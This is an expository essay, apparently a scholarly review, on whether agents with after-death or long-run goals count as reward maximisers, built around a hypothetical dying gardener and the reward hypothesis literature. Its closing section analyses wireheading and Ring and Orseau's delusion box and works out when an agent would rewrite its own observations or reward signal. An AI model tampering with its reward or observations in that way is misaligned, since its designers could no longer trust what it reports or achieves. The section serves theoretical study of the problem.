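# Whether agents with long-run purposes can be represented as reward maximisers

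## The question and the ideas needed to state it

In computer science, reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error, guided by a number called reward. Its textbooks describe the agent as a maximiser, meaning that it acts to make the expected sum of its rewards as large as possible. Cognitive scientists have adopted this description for animals and people. It suits many purposes, such as winning a game or finding food, but fits others badly, especially those that succeed or fail only after the agent no longer exists and can receive no reward. People have such purposes when they write wills or plant slow-growing trees. Whether an agent with such a purpose still counts as a reward maximiser depends on what "maximiser" means, and people use the word in at least three different ways.

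### A gardener with one choice

A hypothetical gardener has one afternoon to live and one choice to make, whether to rest or plant a sapling. Resting gives it comfort worth 1. Planting gives it no comfort but raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.8 that a tree will fruit in the garden after the gardener dies. Fruit is worth 5 to the gardener, whoever eats it, and the values of comfort and fruit are added together.

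| | Rest | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort the gardener receives | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of fruit after its death | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expected worth of the fruit | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Expected worth of everything | 1.5 | 4 |

Planting scores higher than resting, 4 to 1.5, if the gardener counts everything it cares about, but resting scores higher, 1 to 0, if it counts only the comfort that reaches it.

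The 5 measures how much the gardener would give up for fruit. It can't be an amount of pleasure, since the gardener will feel nothing when the tree fruits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way to get such numbers, which is to offer someone a choice between a sure thing and a lottery. In its example, a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Likewise, a gardener who values comfort at 1 and fruit at 5 would be indifferent between certain comfort and a one-in-five chance of fruit. Planting raises the chance of fruit by 0.7, well above the 0.2 needed to break even. Only the proportions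 matter, so the gardener would make the same choice if the values were 10 and 50.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The gardener can illustrate most of the standard terms, which Murphy (2025) sets out at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. The *agent* is whatever chooses, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with, here the soil, the weather and the sapling. At each step the agent takes an *action*, such as resting or planting, and then receives an *observation* from the environment, such as the sight of bare earth. The agent's *history* is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks the next action, which can depend on the whole history. In this example the history is very short and only two policies are worth comparing.

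*Reward* is a number attached to each step of the interaction. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, often with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Value* is the return an agent can expect from a given point if it follows a given policy. If the gardener's only reward is comfort, the value of resting is 1 and the value of planting is 0.

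In decision theory, a *utility function* assigns a number to a whole outcome or a whole history. It ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The 4 and the 1.5 in the table are expected utilities.

The function can cover outcomes or histories, and the difference matters here. Take two worlds in which the gardener plants a tree. In one the tree fruits, and in the other a frost kills it the following spring. A function of outcomes can give 5 to the first world and 0 to the second, but a function of the gardener's history alone must give both the same value, because in each world the gardener saw bare earth, planted and died.

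The definitions don't specify where reward comes from, and Murphy describes two sources. In his account of the Markov decision process, the standard model in which the agent sees the full state of its environment, the environment sends the reward. In his account of a small agent in a big world, the agent computes the reward internally by comparing its own state with its goal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, find a similar ambiguity in the word "received". A received reward could be a number that is in the agent's observation or can be computed from it, or it could be an extra signal supplied by an outside observer. The fruit is not a received reward in either sense. The gardener never observes it, and a neighbour who sees the tree bear fruit cannot tell the gardener, who is gone by then.

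### What "maximiser" can mean

Saying that an agent maximises reward may mean only that its behaviour can be *described* as maximising some expected sum. It may mean, in addition, that the agent *receives* the numbers being summed, or that it *wants* them.

Description is the weakest of these. Decision theorists say that an agent "can be represented as" maximising expected utility when its preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a utility function is a convenient way of writing down an ordering, and it does not require the agent to be selfish. The article attributes the common belief that it does to the selfish preferences often used in economic models. So a gardener that cares about other people's fruit is no harder to describe than one that cares about its own back.

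Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that if reward may depend on the agent's whole history, then for any policy one can easily construct a reward function that makes it optimal. Showing that an agent maximises some sum of rewards therefore tells us rather little about the agent.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a received signal. The word "received" adds the claim that the signal goes to the agent.

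Saying that an agent wants reward adds a claim about what it is after. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a test for this claim. Suppose an agent that has learned from reward to eat pizza must choose between the reward without the pizza and the pizza without the reward. It is a *reward-seeker* if it reliably takes the reward, and an *outcome-directed agent* if it would take the outcome even when no reward reaches it. The test depends only on choices, and under Turner's definition a reward-seeker need not contain an explicit representation of reward. Saying that an agent "wants" something in this sense assumes nothing about feelings.

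Reward's role in a learning system is to change the agent's behaviour. It is natural to suppose that whatever plays this role is also what the agent is trying to get, so the two claims are easily confused. In lecture slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes them as opposing demands on reward: it should be simple enough to match innate signals that drive learning, and it should also be what the agent tries to achieve.

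The forum post *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between target states, which an agent's actions aim at, and success metrics, which measure how well things are going. Eating an ice cream is a target state, and the biological reward signal it causes is a success metric. According to the post, some of the confusion comes from the word "utility", which economists use both for a ranking of the states people want and for the quantity they maximise. The gardener's target state is the fruiting tree, but its fruiting can send back no signal for the gardener to learn from.

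An older argument concerns whether utilities are real. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic reading, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers usually take the first and economists the second. Okasha prefers the mentalistic reading for describing how agents behave, but argues that theorists need the behaviouristic one when they ask how agents ought to choose. The mentalistic reading wouldn't make the gardener a reward-seeker, though. If the 5 is a real feature of its mind, it is the strength of a desire for fruit, not a desire for a number.

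Now suppose the gardener plants. This counts against Receipt, because the choice depends on the expected worth of fruit that the gardener never receives. It also counts against Wanting, because a gardener that wanted the reward it could receive would have rested. It is consistent with Description, because planting maximises the sum of comfort and fruit, which is 4 for planting and 1.5 for resting, and an outside theorist can write down that sum without asking who receives it. Description fails only if the theorist also requires the gardener to receive everything counted in the sum. Then only comfort counts, which is 1 for resting and 0 for planting, so planting looks like a mistake.

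By stipulation, the gardener in this example gets no satisfaction from planting, though a real gardener might. The stipulation is needed because if planting brought satisfaction worth 2, a pure comfort-seeker would plant as well, and the choice would no longer distinguish the two kinds of agent.

A subtler reply, which doesn't involve pleasure, is that the gardener could calculate its own expectation of how the tree will do, 0.8 × 5 = 4, while it is still alive, and treat the result as a reward for planting. This would be a *belief-computed reward*, one the agent calculates as its own expectation of how well an unobserved outcome is going. It remains to be argued whether that number counts as received, and whether the gardener would be planting for the sake of the number or the tree.

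### Distant goals and after-death goals

The gardener has an *after-death goal*, which succeeds or fails only once the agent has stopped observing and acting. A very patient agent may instead have a *distant goal*, which is achieved late but while the agent is still there.

However long the delay before a reward, an agent will still work for it if its discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and the reward is worth more than the effort. Suppose instead that the gardener lives to eat the fruit itself in *k* years, with one step of the interaction per year. Planting still raises the chance of fruit by 0.7, so it beats resting as long as 0.7 × 5 × γ^*k* is greater than 1. With γ at 0.95, the gardener will plant for fruit up to 24 years away. With γ at 0.99, it will plant for fruit up to 124 years away, and with γ at 1 the delay makes no difference.

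No discount factor rescues the original gardener. In Murphy's definitions the return is zero from the moment the interaction ends, so a sum of the agent's rewards has no later step to which the fruit could belong. Setting γ to 1 leaves the comparison where it was, at 1 against 0. (There are other ways of treating death in the formalism, and they give different answers.)

Discounting can even make matters worse. Murphy notes that the discount factor γ can be read as a chance of survival, with the interaction ending at each step with probability 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, an agent expects to last about a hundred steps. With one step per year, fruit due in 20 years gets a weight of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which is the chance that the gardener will be alive to eat it. This weight is right for a gardener that wants to eat the fruit, but one that wants the tree to bear values the fruit just as much in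 the 18 per cent of cases in which the gardener dies first, and discounting leaves those cases out.

An after-death goal also differs from a goal whose result the agent happens not to see. Kosoy's example of the second kind is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually won't see the result when it happens, and may never see it, but she is alive and could in principle pay somebody to find out. Kosoy builds a theory around this possibility, in which the agent can't perceive its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment through an experiment, which may be costly. The essay treats death separately because the theory assumes that the agent's actions and observations go on for ever. The gardener can study how saplings fare in general before it dies, but it can't run an experiment to find out how this one turned out.

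### Three views

There are three main views about agents with long-run purposes. The first is that any coherent purpose can be written as reward if the preferences behind it meet stated conditions; Bowling and colleagues give the most exact version. The second treats a purpose as a utility over the world itself. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) has the agent compute utility from a model of its environment, much as he judges that his dogs are reasonably happy while they are out of sight in the kitchen. The third treats goals as structured representations that combine with one another and with knowledge of the world. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe reward as a notation for such goals, which gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses.

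## The view that every coherent purpose can be written as reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, holds that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal. A scalar is a single number, so an agent with several aims must combine them into one score at each step. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, describes a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas that distinguished reward from pleasure, using the example of an athlete who endures painful training because the reward lies in a goal reached much later.

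The best argument for the hypothesis starts from trade-offs. An agent with several aims sometimes has to give up some of one to get more of another. If its choices are consistent, they imply a rate of exchange between the aims, which puts them on a single scale. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) add that a reward can express trade-offs between objectives and between the present and the future, and that it can come from a person's approval when nobody can define the goal in advance. A reward can also come late. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go, received a reward of 0 at every step until the last, when it received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

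Despite its title, "Reward is enough" by Silver and colleagues mainly defends a different claim from the reward hypothesis, and it warns readers not to confuse the two. The reward hypothesis is about whether every goal can be matched by some reward, while the "reward is enough" hypothesis is about what abilities an agent would develop by maximising a given reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff other squirrels. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might learn about tides, tools and how to persuade people to help.

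Either claim could be true without the other, and only the reward hypothesis matters for the dying gardener. Every goal might have a matching reward even if no agent ever became intelligent by pursuing reward. So criticisms of "reward is enough" don't necessarily count against the reward hypothesis. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation fails to explain knowledge, perception, language and other abilities, which leaves open whether reward can express a goal. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, also reply to Silver and colleagues, but their objection to single numbers does apply to the reward hypothesis, as discussed below under multiple objectives.

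### From preferences to a sum

Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than trying to confirm or refute it.

A *transition* is one observation together with the action that follows it, and a history is a finite sequence of transitions. Since chance affects what happens, a goal on this view is a preference ranking of probability distributions over histories. The ranking determines which histories are desirable without referring to the environment, which limits the histories the agent can bring about.

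An agent's policy and its environment together produce a distribution over histories of each length. A further assumption is that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its distribution always ranks at least as high as the other's. This covers both goals with a deadline and goals that go on indefinitely.

The next ingredient is a set of four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern expected utility theory. Applied to a gardener choosing among fruit, they are:

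- *Completeness.* For any two prospects, the gardener prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes plums at least as much as pears, and pears at least as much as figs, it likes plums at least as much as figs.
- *Independence.* If it prefers a plum to a pear, it also prefers a coin flip between a plum and a fig to the same coin flip between a pear and a fig, however the coin is weighted.
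- *Continuity.* If it prefers plums to pears and pears to figs, some lottery between a plum and a fig is exactly as good to it as a pear for certain.

A ranking meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function *u* over histories whose expectation reproduces the ranking. Bowling and colleagues point out that this is already enough to get a reward. Write *h·t* for the history *h* with the transition *t* added at the end, and let the reward for a step be the utility it adds:

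$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus the utility of the empty one. Suppose the gardener has two hours and wants to spend one digging and the other watering, in either order. A history with one hour of each has utility 1, and every other history has utility 0. After an hour of digging, watering earns a reward of 1 and more digging earns nothing. After an hour of watering, digging earns 1 and more watering earns nothing. The total is 1 for either successful plan and 0 for the rest, which matches their utilities.

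So any goal over histories that satisfies just the first four axioms can be written as a sum of rewards, however long it takes to achieve. The drawback is that the reward *r(t;h)* can depend on the entire past, as the reward for watering depends on what the gardener did before. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer might be unable to compute it.

Most of the literature therefore concentrates on Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition. Abel and Ho give the practical reason: Markov rewards fit many existing planning and learning algorithms because they suit dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by breaking it into single steps.

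### The fifth axiom

To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom of their own, *temporal γ-indifference*. It concerns what happens to the agent's preferences about the future when the same first step comes before every option. Let *A* and *B* be two possible futures (or lotteries over futures), and let *t·A* be *A* with the transition *t* placed in front. The axiom is that, for each transition *t*, there is a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

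$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

The formula means that putting *t* in front of any two futures multiplies the gap between them by γ(*t*). It looks complicated because it has to express this idea about amounts using only preferences.

Suppose *A* is a season with utility 10, *B* is a season with utility 4, and *t* is a day of digging. Digging costs 1 and halves the weight of whatever follows, so γ(*t*) is 0.5. Digging and then *A* is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and digging and then *B* is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The gap between the seasons was 6 and is now 3. With γ(*t*) at 0.5, the weights in the formula are two thirds and one third:

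| | Two-thirds chance | One-third chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Dig, then *A*: 4 | *B*: 4 | 4 |
| Second lottery | Dig, then *B*: 1 | *A*: 10 | 4 |

The gardener is indifferent, so the axiom holds for this pair. But the same γ(*t*) must work for every pair. Let *C* be a failed season with utility 0. Digging and then *C* should be worth −1. If the gardener hates wasted effort and values that sequence at −3, the gap between *A* and *C* shrinks from 10 to 7, a factor of 0.7. No single γ(*t*) for digging fits both pairs, so the axiom fails. The gardener cares about the combination of digging and failure, which a reward assigned to each transition separately can't represent.

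Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed a simpler version of nearly the same condition. Under their "memoryless" axiom, placing the same first step before two prospects never changes which of them the agent prefers. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, the memoryless axiom is equivalent to their own if γ(*t*) may be any non-negative number, but their axiom as stated also requires γ(*t*) to be at most 1.

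The main result is the Markov Reward Theorem. A ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward *r*, a discount γ and a utility function *u*, with the empty history at 0, such that expected utility reproduces the ranking and

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The theorem follows from the axiom by setting *A* to any history *h* and *B* to the empty history, whose utility is 0. The axiom then becomes *u(t·h)* = *u(t)* + γ(*t*)*u(h)*, which is the theorem once *u(t)* is defined as the reward for *t*. Conversely, rearranging the equation recovers the axiom. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history gives the usual discounted sum, except that the discount may vary between transitions.

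This matters for patient agents because the discount is part of the goal, so an engineer can't choose it freely. If the gardener doesn't mind whether a good season comes before or after a day of digging that must happen anyway, γ is 1. If it values each later season less by a constant factor, γ is a constant below 1. The theorem therefore covers a goal 50 years away, as long as the agent's history records whether the goal was achieved. A purpose that gives later success more weight than earlier success would require a γ above the upper limit, though it could still have a history-dependent reward.

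### Whose history counts

The preferences discussed so far are over the agent's own history. Bowling and colleagues call these *subjective goals*. They also consider *objective goals*, which are a designer's preferences over what the designer observes. The designer may see more than the agent, and gives the agent a reward that is already discounted. The theorem also holds for objective goals, with the designer's observations in place of the agent's.

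Bowling and colleagues do not discuss death, so applying their two cases to the dying gardener is an inference from their definitions. If the gardener's purpose is treated as a subjective goal, it does not satisfy the first assumption, because the gardener's history is the same whether or not the tree fruits.

A determined defender could still score the histories. Give 4 to the history in which the gardener plants and 1.5 to the one in which it rests, and the scores reproduce its choice. But the 4 came from multiplying a fruit worth 5 by a chance of 0.8, and the 0.8 is a fact about the garden. In a sandy garden, where planting raises the chance of fruit only from 0.1 to 0.2, planting would have to score 1, and the gardener should rest. It wants the same thing in both gardens. If a goal makes no reference to the environment, as Bowling and colleagues assume, then scores that change with the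 soil cannot be the goal. The gardener might notice sandy soil, in which case the two histories would differ and could have different scores, but the difficulty returns with anything it can't see, such as next spring's frost. (Belief-computed reward raises separate questions.)

Treating the purpose as an objective goal works better. A neighbour who watches the gardener's last afternoon and then the tree has a history that does include the fruit. A reward of 1 for the gardener's comfort and 5 for fruit, with no discounting, satisfies the axioms and ranks planting above resting, with an expected reward of 4 against 1.5. The same rewards work in sandy soil, because only the probabilities change.

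This solution has two problems. The ranking now belongs to the neighbour, although the desire for fruit was the gardener's. And the neighbour cannot pass the reward for fruit to the gardener, who is dead by then. The sum is well defined and correctly describes the gardener's choice, but the gardener never receives the reward that decides it. If we take the word "received" in Sutton's statement literally, after-death goals are counterexamples to it.

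A defender could give up that word or change the assumption about histories. Abel and Ho assume that goals are preferences over histories and that policies inherit those preferences. They treat these assumptions as "semantic axioms", which fix what a reward function stands for. Other semantic axioms are possible, and Abel and Ho call for more work on them. On this reading, after-death goals are preferences about something other than the agent's history, and the theorem doesn't show that they are incoherent.

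The closest parallel in this literature to a purpose that outlasts its agent comes from biology. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem and uses it to distinguish a kind of goal-directedness that operates across generations. A bacterium's instrumental goals, such as regulating its temperature or swimming towards food, operate within its lifetime, but the terminal goal they serve extends beyond it, and the bacterium never finds out what happens to its descendants. The comparison is limited because a lineage does not weigh options as the gardener does.

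### Goals that Markov reward cannot express

The theorem implies that some preferences have no Markov reward. Researchers had been finding examples with a somewhat different test before Bowling and colleagues published the theorem. The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) state that test as a formal version of the reward hypothesis: for any task and any environment, some reward function realises the task in that environment. Under this version, the designer may look at the environment before choosing the reward.

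Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that even this version fails for Markov reward. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice might think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In each case, there are tasks she cannot convey to Bob with any Markov reward.

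One type of failure involves states the agent never reaches. In the *steady-state* case, Bob starts in a left-hand state, and if he takes action 2 there he never reaches the right-hand state. Alice wants a policy on which he takes action 2 on the left and would take action 1 if he were on the right. No reward can make this policy better than one that differs only in what Bob would do on the right, because he never gets there. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical distributions over histories, so on their account Alice cannot prefer one to the other.

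That seems right, but the reply does not extend to the gardener. The gardener's history, or record of events, is also the same whether the tree fruits or freezes, but the events themselves differ.

In the *entailment* case, Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each of two states. The gardener who wants an hour of digging and an hour of watering has the same kind of goal. No Markov reward can express it, because the afternoon reward for watering would have to be higher than the reward for digging, so that digging then watering beats digging twice, and also lower, so that watering then digging beats watering twice. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason, since a Markov reward cannot favour the four consistent policies without also favouring mixtures of them.

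These goals violate the fifth axiom, but adding memory to the state removes the violation. If the gardener's afternoon observation shows whether it has already dug, the reward can depend on that. Abel and others showed in later work how to construct this extra state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds policy rankings that Markov reward cannot induce but reward machines can. A reward machine is a reward function with a small automaton that tracks what has happened.

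Many long-run purposes have this structure. For example, whether handing over money today keeps a promise depends on what somebody promised years ago. But a living agent can keep a record of its promises, so the problem is not specific to death.

Some randomly generated tasks cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, even in small environments. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, and ran it on environments that typically had four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly all settings some sets had no Markov reward, and sets without one became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

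#### Several objectives

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three broader families of tasks. An earlier workshop version had a bolder title, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The later title fits the results better because Sutton's statement of the hypothesis doesn't require reward to be Markov, so a proof about Markov reward refutes it only if we add that requirement.

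A theorem on multiple objectives shows that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. This excludes ranking policies by safety and using speed only to break ties. It also excludes judging a policy by its worst score on any one reward, or by how many targets it meets.

Bowling and colleagues respond that such rankings break the first four axioms. Consider a gardener who wants as much fruit as possible provided that, on average, the water in the well doesn't fall. Plan X yields 10 fruit and lowers the well by 1, plan Y yields 1 fruit and leaves it level, and plan Z yields no fruit and raises it by 1. The gardener prefers Y to X, because X breaks the condition. But on average, a coin flip between X and Z yields 5 fruit and keeps the well level, while a flip between Y and Z yields half a fruit. The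 gardener therefore prefers the flip that includes X, a reversal that the independence axiom forbids.

The strength of this response depends on whether the axioms define a coherent purpose. Putting safety strictly first violates continuity, and it means giving up any amount of speed for the tiniest gain in safety, which few people would do in practice. The well is a harder case, because "take what you like, but don't run it down" is a sensible rule for anyone who cares about the long run. Some researchers prefer to change the formalism. Shuwa Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward dimensions together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers an axiomatic framework for strict priorities.

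These objections apply to some long-run purposes, but they apply equally to purposes that an agent can achieve by lunchtime.

#### Risk

An agent might prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher expected return of 5.5. Economists usually model this caution by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can represent this caution over all possible trajectories, because any Markov reward that ranks them in the same order gives the same returns up to a change of scale and starting point. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

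Memory helps here too. In the example Bowling and colleagues discuss, adding the missing information to the state restores a Markov reward. So Silver and colleagues are right that reward can represent aversion to risk, as long as the state or the reward reflects enough of the past.

The Allais paradox is harder to resolve. In the pairs of lotteries that Maurice Allais devised, many people's choices depend on an outcome that both options share, which violates independence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite it as evidence that the axioms exclude some risk-sensitive objectives. Adding memory cannot remove a violation of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer a similar worry about human irrationality in general by arguing that people may have goals that fit the axioms but pursue them badly. Risk raises no new difficulty for purposes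 that concern what happens after one's death, since one can be cautious or reckless about a tree that one will never see.

#### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate's third family consists of *modal* tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as what occurs. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever returning. In any one environment, a designer could list the states with no way back and penalise them. But no single reward function does this in all environments, because the list changes with the environment. Skalse and Abate count this as a failure because, they argue, the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments the designer doesn't know in detail.

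The modal task is the case most like the dying gardener. When the reward may depend only on the gardener's history, one reward suits rich soil (4 for planting, 1.5 for resting) and another suits sandy soil (1 and 1.5), but no single reward suits both. In both cases, the agent's history leaves out something that the goal is about. The gardener's history leaves out an event that a neighbour can see, while in the modal task the missing fact is a possibility, and a person could watch the agent for ever without seeing it.

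#### Values that resist comparison

The last challenge is to completeness. *Three Dogmas* discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that people may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between two jobs would take whichever one paid an extra pound a year, whereas a person who can't compare them might still be unable to choose. A reward function can represent indifference, but it can't leave two options unranked.

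Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and mention alternative axiom systems that drop completeness. Their theorem doesn't answer the challenge, since it applies only to goals that satisfy completeness. This problem affects purposes that extend beyond one's own life. The gardener's table relied on the assumption that an afternoon's comfort is worth one fifth as much as fruit for strangers. Real people might have no such rate, and without one, the calculation in favour of planting can't be done.

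### The triviality objection

Kosoy points out that one can construct a reward to make any policy optimal, which leads to the opposite complaint, that reward expresses too much. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same state, even one as pointless as walking into the garden wall every morning, is optimal if the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the policy for ever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, and no other policy can earn more.

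Silver and colleagues, who defend reward, accept that in principle a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they intend their hypothesis to be much stronger. Skalse and Abate call the problem of expressing a task "rather trivial" if the reward only has to make one such policy optimal. This is one reason they ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Another is that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters.

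The objection does not apply to the Markov Reward Theorem, which requires much more than one optimal policy. A single reward and discount must reproduce the agent's preferences between all distributions over histories, including those it will never face. Some preferences cannot be represented this way, as the digging and watering example shows. But the theorem takes the preferences as given. Someone who has only watched the wall-walker can attribute to it a consistent preference for hitting walls, and the theorem will supply a matching reward whether or not the attribution is right.

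Sutton's phrase "well thought of" offers a way to keep the reward hypothesis from being trivial. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal when that is a useful way to understand its behaviour. A reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does anyway explains nothing, so it wouldn't qualify. But this reading also makes the hypothesis harder to establish. Bowling and colleagues interpret "well thought of" as the existence of a reward and discount that give the right ranking, and existence doesn't establish usefulness. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) denies the usefulness outright, describing the reward hypothesis as a barrier to progress on long, complex tasks such as the video game Zelda. It argues for planning directly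 with goals and constraints, because maximising reward makes the resulting plans hard to interpret.

An observer can separate informative rewards from trivial ones in practice by changing the environment and checking which rewards still predict what the agent does. This test is restrictive, because Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose an observer sees the gardener plant in rich soil. A reward for planting and a reward for fruit both explain this. In sandy soil, the reward for planting predicts that the gardener will plant again, while the reward for fruit predicts that it will rest. If it rests, the reward for planting only redescribed what the observer had already seen.

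When a goal concerns what happens after the agent's death, the reward that does better on this test is the one the agent cannot receive. The gardener could receive a reward for planting, but somebody would have to rewrite it for every new garden. A reward for fruit would arrive after the gardener's death, but it predicts the gardener's choice in every garden.

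## The view that a purpose is a utility over the world, not over a received signal

On this view, an agent cares about a state of the world, and its observations matter only as evidence of that state. If the fruit predicts the gardener's choices better than any signal the gardener receives, the simplest conclusion is that the gardener's purpose is the fruit. Much of the work behind the view comes from researchers interested in designing artificial agents. De Blanc (2011) gives their usual reason in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which is that an agent's builders care about the changes it makes to its environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

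In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter explain the difference with chess. A reward-based player tries to make its sensors report a win, while a *utility agent* tries to reach a winning position on the board. They compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions to anyone who enters it. The reward-based agent would enter the machine, but the utility agent would not.

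The two players usually make the same moves, because a player normally has to win to get a report of a win. Their moves differ when a player can get the report without winning.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They model their agents on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

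The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that affects the world and one that controls how the box changes the signals coming back from it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't initially know about the box, but it can find out by experimenting.

For a reinforcement learning agent, the reward is part of the observation and lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can have the box replace it with a constant 1. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it would earn without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because it yields 1 at every step if the box is real. Abstaining yields *r* if the box is real and at most 1 if it isn't. As Hibbard summarises the argument, the agent will use the box once

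$$p > p\,r + (1-p)$$

Suppose the agent is 0.9 sure that the box exists and earns 0.8 without it. Using the box is worth at least 0.9, and abstaining is worth at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, so the agent uses the box. In general, it will use the box whenever *p* > 1/(2 − *r*), where *p* is its confidence that the box exists and *r* is what it earns without it. This threshold is about 83 per cent when *r* is 0.8 and just over 99 per cent when *r* is 0.99.

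Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The algebra is fine, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent will explore enough to become confident that the box exists. Their agent also maximises observed reward by definition, so the argument does not show whether training by reward produces such agents.

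This behaviour is called wireheading, after experiments James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a bar to send current into their brains' reward centres. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the parallel with reinforcement learning agents exact, because in both cases an action raises the reward directly.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if the goal is defined by what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose such an agent is a gardener whose goal is to see a seedling, then blossom, then fruit. Growing a real tree takes ten steps, so it is worth 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1024. A delusion box, which lets the agent choose its own observations, can display the three sights in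 three steps. If the gardener assigns probability *p* to the box existing, trying to use it is worth at least *p*/8. This is more than 1/1024 whenever *p* is above 1/128, so the gardener will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the box exists.

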